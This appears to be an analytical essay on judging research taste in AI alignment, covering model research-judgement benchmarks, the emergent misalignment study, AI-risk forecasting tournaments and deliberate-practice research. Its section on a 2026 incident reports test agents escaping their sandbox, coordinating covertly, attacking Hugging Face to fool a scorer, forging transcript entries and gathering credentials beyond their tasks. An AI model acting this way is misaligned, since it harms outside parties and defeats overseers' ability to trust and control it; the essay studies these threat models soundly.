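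In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run. They later ignored any improvement smaller than that. They also usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment and often made several changes at once. A mentor could probably explain the experts' habits in an afternoon, although the transcripts can't show how much these habits contributed to the scores.

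The experts also learned to write more specific descriptions of their experiments during their attempts. An automated monitor checked each description before it reached the Coder and sent back those that were too vague, with reasons. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. One would expect this drop from immediate feedback that identifies the mistake, but later experiments may have been easier to describe, and writing a complete description isn't the same as having a good idea.

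These results concern tactical taste in nearly ideal conditions. The best human attempts included about 49 proposed experiments each, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge two limits. They chose problems that were easy to score, and they assigned the problems, so they did not test whether anyone could choose a good one.

They also tested two models with worse feedback. In versions of four problems, they told the models that a score existed but not how they would calculate it, and withheld the validation data that a researcher would normally use to check her progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. No humans attempted these versions, so we don't know whether experts would have done better.

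Both models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data were often a poor guide to its scores on the hidden test. The models' position was much closer to that of an alignment researcher, who has to design a test that stands in for an outcome she can't see. Unlike her, Jaffe and Sherburn could check the real scores to see which model's tests were the better substitute.

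In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts after reading what the same researcher had already tried. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the models' errors relative to how much scores typically changed from one experiment to the next. Always predicting that the next score would equal the last one would give an error of 0.61. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated from the variation in scores that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures.

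So about a third of the simple forecaster's error was noise that better research taste could not remove. This matters when judging a newcomer by her predictions, because if an experiment would have given a different result the next day, she may have nothing to learn from predicting it wrongly.

### Testing the proposals that came last

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six AI models on seven recent papers each. The models proposed small follow-up experiments, ranked them, and gave the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set in advance. Usually, nobody sees how rejected ideas would have turned out, but here a separate AI system attempted all 415 proposals, including those ranked last, without knowing the rankings. Three other models assessed the results.

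The models' favourite proposals were the most valuable more often than a random choice would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than whichever proposal the model had written down first. The models' probabilities were better than the overall success rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The original model's searching and reading of the code therefore had not clearly helped it to predict.

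Kanke had no human comparison group and used models to judge what counted as valuable. His design is more useful here than his results because a research group could copy it. If its experiments are small, a group can give a few of its lowest-ranked proposals to someone who doesn't know the ranking. The research leads in the earlier example never ran this test.

Anyone scoring predictions against a threshold would have to choose it carefully. On one paper, Kanke's models proposed the same test four times, and all three reviewers thought that every result supported the hypothesis. Three of the proposals predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth predicted at least 8 and failed. A newcomer who scored her predictions this way could understand the problem correctly and still be marked wrong because she set an ambitious target.

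Other tests compare proposals with researchers' choices instead of with results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers from before 2026, then checked how closely the proposals matched papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers' ideas about 18% as closely as those papers matched one another, and the figure for cited literature was 26%. This measures whether models propose what the field is about to do, which can be the wrong choice.

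Zhong and colleagues recognised that an unpublished proposal might be an overlooked opportunity. They asked experts to review proposals without knowing their source, and the experts gave the worst reviews to those that resembled no human paper. But the experts were again judging ideas before seeing results. Kanke mentions an earlier study in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, and a follow-up in which researchers carried out the ideas and the AI's advantage disappeared. Wen's 33 unpublished pairs came from the same project.

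Jaffe and Sherburn note that Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which asks models to judge AI safety research proposals, scores the models by whether they agree with experts rather than by experimental results. A newcomer who trained on such a benchmark would learn to agree with senior researchers, which might be very useful for getting a job, but she would also learn their mistakes.

### A result that alignment researchers did not expect

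In at least one case, people tried to predict a result about misalignment itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a hidden security flaw. The examples dealt only with code, but afterwards the model sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. When someone asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis. It gave misaligned answers to about 6% of a set of questions the team had fixed in advance, and to about 20% of a smaller set chosen to show the effect.

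Evans told Filan (2025) that the team surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, before releasing the paper. He added in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the team had not told respondents it had already found the result. When he announced the paper, he said that respondents had rated how surprising each result would be on a long list that included the real ones. They found the real results highly surprising. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the survey as pre-registered, meaning that the team committed to a plan before collecting the answers.

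The design has a clear advantage over asking people afterwards, when many would have said they had expected the results. Mixing the real results with invented ones also stopped respondents from guessing what the team wanted to hear. But calling a result surprising doesn't show how likely a respondent thought it was. A researcher with good judgement could give a result a 20% chance and still reasonably be surprised by it.

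It matters more that the team chose this result for the survey because it had surprised them. Researchers who can predict nineteen results out of twenty will look like poor predictors if someone surveys them only about the twentieth. A fair test would also include many unsurprising results, since by the earlier calculation it takes about 153 questions to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from a coin flip. Alignment researchers could collect that many fairly quickly, because experiments on current models produce results in days or weeks, whereas forecasts of AI progress and harm take longer to resolve.

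The survey is still relevant to threat-model taste, because it concerned how training could accidentally make a model misaligned. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. But in early 2024 Hubinger had listed misaligned personas as a possible route to catastrophe, and personas are now a leading explanation of the effect. The training examples seem to make the model's usual helpful character more malicious in general, perhaps because it would be strange for a character to be malicious only about code. So researchers could have had roughly the right threat model and still failed to predict what it would look like in an experiment.

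Evans's team did not predict the effect either. He told Filan that they were studying self-knowledge in models when they noticed that a model trained on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. Betley asked it some unrelated questions to see whether it really was misaligned. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken the model. The team then trained other models on similar examples with secure code, and the effect almost vanished.

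Evans finds it worrying that nobody noticed the effect earlier, since he doesn't think it was very hard to discover and it might have been visible in the original GPT-4. Filan said it would not have occurred to him to look for it. Thinking to look for an effect is part of research taste, but a prediction test can't measure it because whoever writes the test has already thought of the question.

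## Forecasts about advanced AI that can already be checked

Threat models depend on guesses about how quickly AI will advance and how later systems will behave. A few groups wrote down such guesses early enough that events have already settled some of them, so we can now check how much is known about the outcomes and who predicted them correctly.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of guesses comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Three months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback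 on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. (This is the Tetlock who scored the political experts.)

Participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then discussed the questions online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. Finally, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. The first two rows of this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the third comes from Longterm Wiki.

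| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and months of paid argument changed few minds. This was probably partly due to the format. One participant commented on the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details and could only go by their notes. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

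The estimates may also reflect little knowledge of particular threats. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which would make sense if much of the difference came from a general sense of how dangerous the world is. The wording of the question may matter too. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

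### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of these were about AI systems' results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

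| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but this is far too high, because anyone who underestimated language models in general was likely to get all four wrong.

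The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI don't necessarily show that they understood it better, because they also expected more progress in green technology, where there was less than either group had forecast. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have done well on AI and badly on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

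The institute then checked whether people with better short-run scores held any particular view of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the scores don't show whose threat models to trust. This doesn't mean that accuracy is irrelevant to threat models. The organisers had found surprisingly close agreement on 45 shorter-run questions between the participants most and least worried about AI, and people who make the same short-run forecasts get the same scores, whatever they believe about 2100.

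### The 2026 panel

In late 2025 the institute asked its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still too low, but the error was smaller than the percentages suggest.

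Much the same happened a few months later. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026, when the best figure was 1.5 hours, the institute asked its panel how high it would go by the end of the year. The median expert gave 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same survey asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

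Superforecasters' views do seem to be moving closer to those of experts. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in the summer of 2025 and again in this survey. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Nine months of news may have shifted the superforecasters' views more than the tournament's debates did, although the tournament asked about danger rather than impact and had different participants.

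The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to threat models. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything that large could happen. The disagreement is therefore partly about how governments will react to a disaster, which results about current models can't settle.

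These forecasts have barely begun to resolve. The experts thought the smaller event had a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, or about 15% overall. Another question was when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

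### A scenario and its grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story's first nine months with what happened. Progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

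The overall grade depends heavily on the method of calculation. Averaging over kinds of prediction gives 58–66%, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 are about computing power. METR's time horizons were on schedule compared with the forecasters' model at the time, but a third too slow compared with a graph the forecasters had drawn incorrectly. The forecasters explain these choices openly, but they were grading their own predictions. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the dates had moved slightly earlier again by August 2026.

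Most of the grades are about speed, but the story also predicted how models would behave. It predicted that a model would hide evidence of having failed a task in a few staged demonstrations, and that models in ordinary use would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The authors list the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025, which users had partly provoked, as a possible counterexample to the second prediction. The story's main danger, that superhuman systems turn out to have aims of their own, comes in the part set in 2027.

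### The Hugging Face incident

The most informative evidence about threat models so far came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public models. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working on a task by itself, had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents gained both, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

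OpenAI asked three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it reasoned that it should not harm a real outside service. Another agent then posted a signal to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

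The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right string for any task. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

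OpenAI blames the agents' persistence partly on impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. This may have contributed to the attack, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The three investigators had six days on site and looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. METR has since called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs. These investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

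Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. Good threat-model taste ought to prevent this kind of mistake, where people have the evidence but miss what it means.

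### Three early claims

The incident bears on three claims that researchers made well before it. The first is that AI systems will engage in reward hacking. OpenAI points to its own example from a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The second is that models will behave differently when they believe they are being tested. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI cooperates until it is strong enough not to need to. The third is that agents will go beyond what people have authorised. One reason to expect this, from Hubinger's early 2024 list of threat models, is that training on long tasks could favour models that seek resources and influence.

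| Claim | Observed in 2025 and 2026 | Not yet observed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Cheating became more elaborate, up to an attack on an outside company to learn about a scorer | Reward hacking that causes deaths or a large disaster |
| Different behaviour under test | Anthropic traced test awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 to a training dataset; OpenAI's agents acted on a false belief about their scorer | A model that behaves well in tests so as to be released, then turns on its developers |
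| Exceeding authorised scope | Agents obtained internet access, entered another company's systems and took administrator rights at OpenAI | A lasting hidden deployment, or a bid for power unconnected with any task |

Reward hacking is the best match, but it was also the easiest to predict, since OpenAI had already seen it in a simple game.

The second claim matches less well than it might appear. Bostrom's AI behaves well while people are testing it, whereas these agents behaved badly during a test because of what they believed about the scoring. They also worked hard on ways to alter their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found forged entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than a person, though the same techniques would also work on a person reading the transcript.

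The third claim has gained the most support. Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their instructions and carried on. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This looks quite like the pursuit of resources that worried Hubinger. However, the group existed to beat a scorer, and most of its members had tasks they couldn't complete.

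People who had these threat models in mind still didn't foresee the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating. She had assumed that only a few agents were involved, that any contact between them was incidental, and that they were after the answers. She had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another or to tamper with their records. Cotra already had experience in the field, and the tournament's organisers had taken some of their questions from her report on AI timelines. As with emergent misalignment, researchers had roughly the right kind of threat model but couldn't have used it to describe their findings in advance.

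### Why a match is weak evidence of taste

A claim that AI systems will game their objectives gives no date, scale or type of system, so almost nothing that happened could have counted against it. It fits both a boat going round in circles and 700 agents attacking a company. Whoever made the claim deserves some credit, particularly if others were denying it at the time, but it is hard to say how much.

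People also tend to score only the predictions that came true. A writer who makes twenty independent predictions, each with a one in ten chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right, and admirers will quote that one. The three claims in the table have the same problem, since each was included partly because something like it happened. A fair list would also include the worry that pre-training alone would produce a coherent misaligned model, which Hubinger now considers less likely. Very few forecasters publish a complete record, but the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions.

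Hindsight makes forecasts seem to match events more closely than they did. In late July, someone who had predicted that agents would steal answers could have claimed success, but a month later the credit would have gone to someone who had predicted tampering with scorers. OpenAI measured the growth in cheating only after the attack, using monitors it had adjusted to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. An event this complicated has so many details that supporters of most threat models can find a detail that fits theirs.

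The most serious difficulty is that rival theories often predict the same early signs. One theory is that training taught the agents to satisfy a scorer by almost any means, and that they went to extremes because many of their tasks were impossible. A Hugging Face employee took a similar view when he told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things," and a commenter on Cotra's post suggested that communicating and hiding information were just useful for completing the task. The other theory, closer to Cotra's worry, is that groups of agents can come to share aims that continue beyond any one task. Both theories would predict cheating, secret messages and altered records.

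OpenAI's figures slightly support the first theory. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks on the message board, as one would expect if frustration was driving the agents. But agents with easier tasks presumably finished sooner and had less time to find the board, so the second theory could also explain the figures. The difference matters because giving agents an honest way to report that they are stuck might largely solve the problem if the first theory is right, but do little if the second is.

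### What a dated prediction can settle

Theories that agree about past results can still predict different future ones. Cotra has made one dated forecast, that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be capable of setting up a hidden deployment of themselves inside an AI company. The forecast has a clear deadline but is hard to score, because agents might be capable of this and not do it, or do it and not be caught.

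A better test would be one on which the two theories give different answers. Suppose that OpenAI runs a new set of evaluations for six months in which every task has a solution and agents lose nothing by reporting that they are stuck. Believers in lasting aims might give a 40% chance that investigators will find large-scale unauthorised cooperation anyway, and believers in the scorer theory 10%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A researcher who starts with a 25% belief in lasting aims, or odds of 1 to 3, then applies Bayes' rule:

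new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if aims last ÷ chance of the result if they don't)

- If investigators find such cooperation, the new odds are 1/3 × 0.40/0.10 = 4/3, so her belief rises from 25% to about 57%.
- If they find none, the new odds are 1/3 × 0.60/0.90 = 2/9, so it falls to about 18%.

She learns something from either result. A clean result is evidence against lasting aims at 1.5 to one, so six independent clean results would be evidence at about eleven to one. In the earlier example of two researchers who disagreed about the chance of catastrophe, each outcome was an entire future, and they needed ten outcomes to get evidence that strong.

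The calculation also shows that researchers learn very little from a clean result when agents can alter records to hide what they do. If investigators would miss half of all such cooperation, the chances of finding it fall to 20% and 5%. Finding it would still favour lasting aims by four to one, but finding nothing would lower her belief in lasting aims only from 25% to about 22%.

Supporters of each theory would have to agree on the numbers before the test and look for questions on which they differ. The tournament's participants mostly hadn't done this for AI risk. They do disagree on one of the open questions, where the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level general AI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on how fast AI develops, but not on whether it is dangerous.

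A good test of this kind provides more evidence about theories than about the people who hold them, because one result can change every researcher's view of a threat model but adds only one case to each forecaster's record.

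## Trials of practice and training

A researcher may wait months for a dated forecast to add one case to her record, whereas a violinist can play a difficult passage fifty times in an evening and hear the result each time. Psychologists have long argued about how much of a musician's skill comes from this kind of practice. Others have run randomised trials of training for forecasters, whose task is closer than a musician's to judging threat models.

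### What deliberate practice requires

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that experts owe most of their skill to deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve a person's current performance. They distinguished it from play, which is done for enjoyment, and from work, where mistakes have serious consequences and people stick to methods they trust. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with perhaps one or two testing a particular weakness, but he can face several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher. A research project is more like the game, because a newcomer who is bad at noticing unfair comparisons might meet two important ones in six months, both while she is hurrying to finish.

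Experienced workers can also stop improving well below the level they could reach. Ericsson and colleagues mention typesetters with about ten years of experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks under a bonus scheme that rewarded better performance. In a later handbook chapter, Ericsson wrote that people may not improve further through routine work once they are proficient. This fits the findings on the university therapists whose results did not improve with experience.

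The 1993 article's list of requirements came from research on learning. A person must understand the task, try to improve, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses her errors and chooses the next exercise. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, add that she must be able to picture the performance she is aiming for.

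| Requirement | Violin practice | Threat-model work |
|---|---|---|
| A known standard | The player knows how the passage should sound | Missing, because nobody knows which threat models are correct |
| Immediate feedback | She hears each wrong note | Missing for the final outcome; experiments on current models give partial feedback |
| Repetition | She plays the passage again and adjusts | Missing for whole threat models; possible for parts of the work, such as finding the weakest step in an argument |
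| A teacher with proven methods | Her teacher's earlier pupils became soloists | Mentors exist, but nobody can check whether their students judge threat models better |

The lack of a standard is the most serious problem, because the other requirements depend on having one. Giving feedback means comparing an attempt with the standard, repetition helps only if each attempt can come closer to it, and a teacher shows that her methods work by producing pupils who reach it. Without a standard, a mentor can still tell a newcomer within minutes that one step of her threat model doesn't follow from the last. Practice will probably improve her arguments, but people can argue well for a danger that doesn't exist.

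### The violinists

To test their theory, Ericsson and colleagues recruited 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors thought ten of them could become international soloists. Another ten were good students from the same department, and the last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. The better groups had practised more, and the researchers concluded that practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts.

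Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* turned this into the rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Ericsson and Harwell reply that the study gave no evidence for a magic number, and that 25,000 hours would be a better estimate of the practice needed to win an international piano competition.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups. The Berlin interviewers had told students the purpose of the study, which might have influenced the students' estimates.

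| Group | Average hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Average hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the best violinists had practised slightly less than the good ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Practice explained 26% of the variation in skill there, compared with 48% in Berlin, although the two figures come from slightly different comparisons. Both studies were too small to give precise estimates. The 95% range for the average practice time of Berlin's best group ran from 2,894 to 11,926 hours, which includes the good group's average.

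In each study, the least accomplished students had practised much less than the others. This doesn't prove that practice made the difference, because nobody assigned the students different amounts of practice. A child who plays well probably enjoys practising more and gets more encouragement. But it's plausible that practice takes a violinist from ordinary to good, and that something else separates the good from the best. Macnamara and Maitra also asked about practice designed by a teacher, which predicted skill no better than practice alone did.

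### How much practice explains across fields

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 157 results from 88 studies, with 11,135 participants. For each field they calculated the share of the variation in performance that went with the amount of practice, which is the square of the correlation between the two. They published a correction in 2018, and the revised figures appear in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

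| Field | Variation explained, 2014 | Variation explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions, which seems discouraging for training researchers, comes from only seven results. These covered 321 people who were programmers, military pilots, soccer referees or insurance sellers. Judging by the significance level in the 2014 article, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.25, in which case practice would explain about 6% of the variation.

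Macnamara and colleagues also grouped the results by how predictable the activity was. In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. One would expect this pattern from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Threat-model work surely belongs at the unpredictable end.

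Practice also explained more of the variation in performance when people recalled their practice in an interview (20%) than when they kept a log (5%). Logs are probably more accurate, so some of the larger figures may be too high because successful people remembered practicing more than they did.

However, these percentages don't measure how much a person would gain from practising. One college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling 7 to recalling 79. If ten people had all done the same 200 hours, practice would have explained none of the differences among them, even if it had made each of them ten times better. Macnamara and colleagues wanted to know why people differ, so they left out experiments that compared trained people with untrained people. A newcomer deciding whether to practise needs the results of those experiments.

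Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of a chess club in Buenos Aires, in which players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. If the practice needed to develop research judgement varies as much, a fixed six-month training programme will be far too short for some newcomers and longer than others need.

### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson objected that most of the activities in the analysis were not deliberate practice. He and Harwell pointed out that the analysis counted hours nursing students spent in lectures and athletes spent watching their sport on television. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* argues that most of the people studied were not experts and that the "professionals" included insurance agents.

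Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the data and kept only results that met three criteria: the study measured a reproducible performance, the practice was aimed at improving that performance, and people practised alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 results were left. The average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, about twice the corrected figure for the full analysis.

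They then raised this to 61% by allowing for errors in measurement. People misremember how much they practised, and a single tournament is an imperfect measure of skill, so the observed correlation is lower than the true one. The standard correction is:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the practice estimates × reliability of the performance measure)

A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, which raises the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.78 (0.54 ÷ √0.48), so that practice explains 61% of the variation in performance. Hambrick and colleagues note that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. With 0.8 for both, the corrected correlation is about 0.68 and practice explains 46%. Whether practice explains more than half of the variation therefore depends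 on the reliability of the practice estimates, which is uncertain.

Hambrick and colleagues also accuse Ericsson of changing his criteria. In an earlier commentary he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including his own study of darts players, which he had cited elsewhere as evidence for deliberate practice. He has sometimes said that a teacher must design the practice and sometimes that the performer can. He is clearly right that watching television shouldn't count as practice. A stricter analysis should find a stronger relationship, but it is hard to say how much stronger because he chose the criteria after the results were known.

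Ericsson's reply supports the value of practice less for research than for chess or music, because no result from the professions met his criteria. It removes one reason to think practice hardly matters in the professions, but it provides no evidence that practice does matter there. Ericsson and Harwell also reserve the term "deliberate practice" for fields with well-developed knowledge of how to train people. By that definition, alignment researchers can't yet do deliberate practice for threat models. They can at most do what Ericsson called purposeful practice, in which a person works on a specific weakness without an expert teacher. In the reanalysis, purposeful practice correlated with performance almost as strongly as deliberate practice did (0.51 and 0.56), and the difference could be due to chance. But this evidence comes from activities like chess, where a player who practises alone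 still finds out whether she wins.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project ran the best trial of training in judgement. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered the project's team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training and compared them with others who received none.

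Training took less than an hour each year. Collins describes two versions in *Better forecasting*. One taught people to develop scenarios by examining their assumptions, identifying what was driving events, considering the best and worst cases, and making sure that the probabilities of all possible answers added up to 100%. The other taught probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from how often similar events have happened before.

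Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the four years. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in a forecast, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that Bashar al-Assad will still be president of Syria on a certain date, and he is. Her score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. To score 6% to 11% better, she would have needed to say about 71% or 72%.

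The gain is small, but the training takes less than an hour, and most attempts to train people out of their biases have done little. No forecaster could have noticed the gain in her own results. If she always gives the more likely answer a 70% probability and is right 70% of the time, her average score is 0.42, but individual scores vary a lot (standard deviation 0.37). To detect a 10% improvement by the same standard of proof as before, she would need about 940 questions before the training and 940 after it, far more than the project asked. As at the Calgary centre, the effect could be seen only in pooled records.

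Trained forecasters had an advantage throughout the four years. The project offered training every year, so repeated training kept working, but it is unclear how long the benefit of a single session lasts. A research programme would probably benefit from repeating the training annually, since it takes so little time.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, working in teams and "tracking", which meant putting the best forecasters together, all improved both calibration and discrimination. The organisers could identify the best forecasters within a year because the questions resolved quickly. Anyone who tried to use tracking for threat models would have to choose people by reputation.

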